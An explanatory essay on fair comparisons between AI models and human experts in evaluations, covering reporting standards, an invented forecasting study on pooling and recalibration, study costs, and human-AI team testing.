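STREAM is a reporting standard, so a company can meet it by disclosing that the human and AI tests differed. Disclosure is still useful, because a reader who knows that 15 experts answered once and the model answered five times can allow for the difference. Companies' reports fell short of the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that they included many details inconsistently and all omitted a few of the same ones.

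The government guidance mostly concerns AI tested without people. The international network excludes trials of AI assistance and tests that require expert judgment. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announced in January 2026, is also limited to automated tests, though NIST expects to issue voluntary guidelines for other kinds. For now, researchers who want a rule about recalibrating or pooling human answers have to write their own.

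### Redesigning a forecasting study

Suppose a company runs its forecasting model ten times on each of 200 questions, averages the forecasts and recalibrates the result. The model gets a Brier score of 0.152. One expert answers each question once and scores 0.165, and the company announces that its model forecasts better than experts. All numbers in this example are invented.

To make the study fair, the company recruits ten experts, who each answer every question alone. It adds 100 older questions, whose only purpose is to fit the recalibration. Before collecting any answers, it publishes the number of runs, the time limit and the formulas for averaging and recalibrating. It then fits four constants, for single and pooled forecasts on each side, and calculates eight scores:

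| Invented Brier scores | AI | Experts | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, raw | 0.170 | 0.165 | −0.005 |
| Single, recalibrated | 0.160 | 0.163 | +0.003 |
| Pooled, raw | 0.164 | 0.150 | −0.014 |
| Pooled, recalibrated | 0.152 | 0.144 | −0.008 |

The single scores are averages over ten runs or ten experts, so nobody could pick a lucky run or a weak expert. The original expert was typical.

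The company's announced lead of 0.013 came from comparing the AI's best score with the experts' worst. Pairing each of the four AI scores with each of the four expert scores gives 16 comparisons, and the AI is ahead in only five of them.

Pooling improves the experts' score by 0.015 and the AI's by only 0.006, because experts know different things, while ten runs of one model share most of their errors. Recalibration improves the AI's score by 0.010 and the experts' by only 0.002, because the AI hedges more. Together, the two steps improve the AI's score by 0.018, which is more than the sum of their separate gains (0.016). If a study only removed one step at a time from the finished system, pooling would appear to contribute 0.008 and recalibration 0.012, which add up to more than the whole improvement. Testing all four combinations (neither step, each step alone, and both) avoids this double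 counting.

The relevant comparison depends on the reader. A small firm that can afford one analyst, and would get all ten runs and the recalibration with the product, can rely on the announced lead of 0.013. For an intelligence agency with ten forecasters on staff, the relevant comparison is the last row, where the experts lead by 0.008. For someone asking whether the model is a better forecaster than an expert, it is the single scores, but they don't show which is better. If individual experts' scores typically vary by 0.015, the average of ten has a typical error of about 0.005, as large as the bigger of the two gaps between single scores.

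### When experts cost too much

Cost is the most practical objection. If each expert in the example spends ten minutes on each of 300 questions, the study needs 500 hours of their time. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers, that comes to $75,000, while the model's runs might cost very little.

But the extra comparisons are nearly free once the experts have answered, because all four of their scores come from the same forecasts. The company could also have each expert answer 90 randomly assigned questions. This would cost $22,500 and provide three forecasts per question to compare with three runs of the model. Cowley and colleagues saved money in a similar way, by choosing 200 trials to represent a much larger set of images. If the company also published every individual answer, later researchers could pool or recalibrate the forecasts without hiring anyone.

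A company that can afford only one expert can still publish the comparison, but it should say that its system beat one expert and give the model's single raw score.

### When an exact match is impossible or unhelpful

Some processing has no human equivalent. An expert can't answer the same question ten times without remembering the earlier attempts, and ten different experts are not an exact substitute, because each brings different knowledge. In the example, this difference probably helps the experts in the pooled rows. Researchers can still measure the effect of the extra runs by scoring the model with and without them. They can then choose the closest practical human alternative, such as a group that costs the same, and explain how it differs.

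Matching can also handicap AI. A test that barred a model from writing out its reasoning, because people in the study had only ten seconds, would reveal little about what the model can do. According to the international network, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but how strictly they standardise the way models produce those answers depends on the purpose of the test. A screen designed for people may hide a model's ability, as may a prompt that suits a different model.

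A study should normally let each side work in the way that suits it, and add the restricted version as a second condition. In the experiments with coached debaters, only the full-speed test showed the AI's practical advantage, and the slowed-down test was needed to explain it.

### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers think that contests between people and AI are the wrong thing to study. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that such benchmarks encourage developers to build replacements for workers. These benchmarks also give little credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn. They cite Bansal and others, who found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people can find it hard to predict when a complex model will be wrong. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should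 Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen. Tests with simulated users would come next, and real participants would test systems close to release. For a first study, they suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. They would also test people without AI before and after, to see whether working with it had improved their skills.

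Few tests of this kind exist. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people, AI, and people working with AI on programming problems. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their own evaluations.

It is better to study teams when people will work with the AI in practice, but this raises the same matching problems as any uplift trial. Kulveit and colleagues identify people's skill at working with AI as an important source of distortion. They also acknowledge that current simulated users probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real people, so simulated users can't solve this problem.

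A team's score also means little without the scores of its members. Suppose people alone get 60% of a set of questions right and people with AI get 75%. If the AI alone gets 65%, the team is doing better than either could separately. If the AI alone gets 85%, the team is doing worse than the AI would by itself, as happened with the doctors who used GPT-4, and the developers should find out why before adding more collaboration features.
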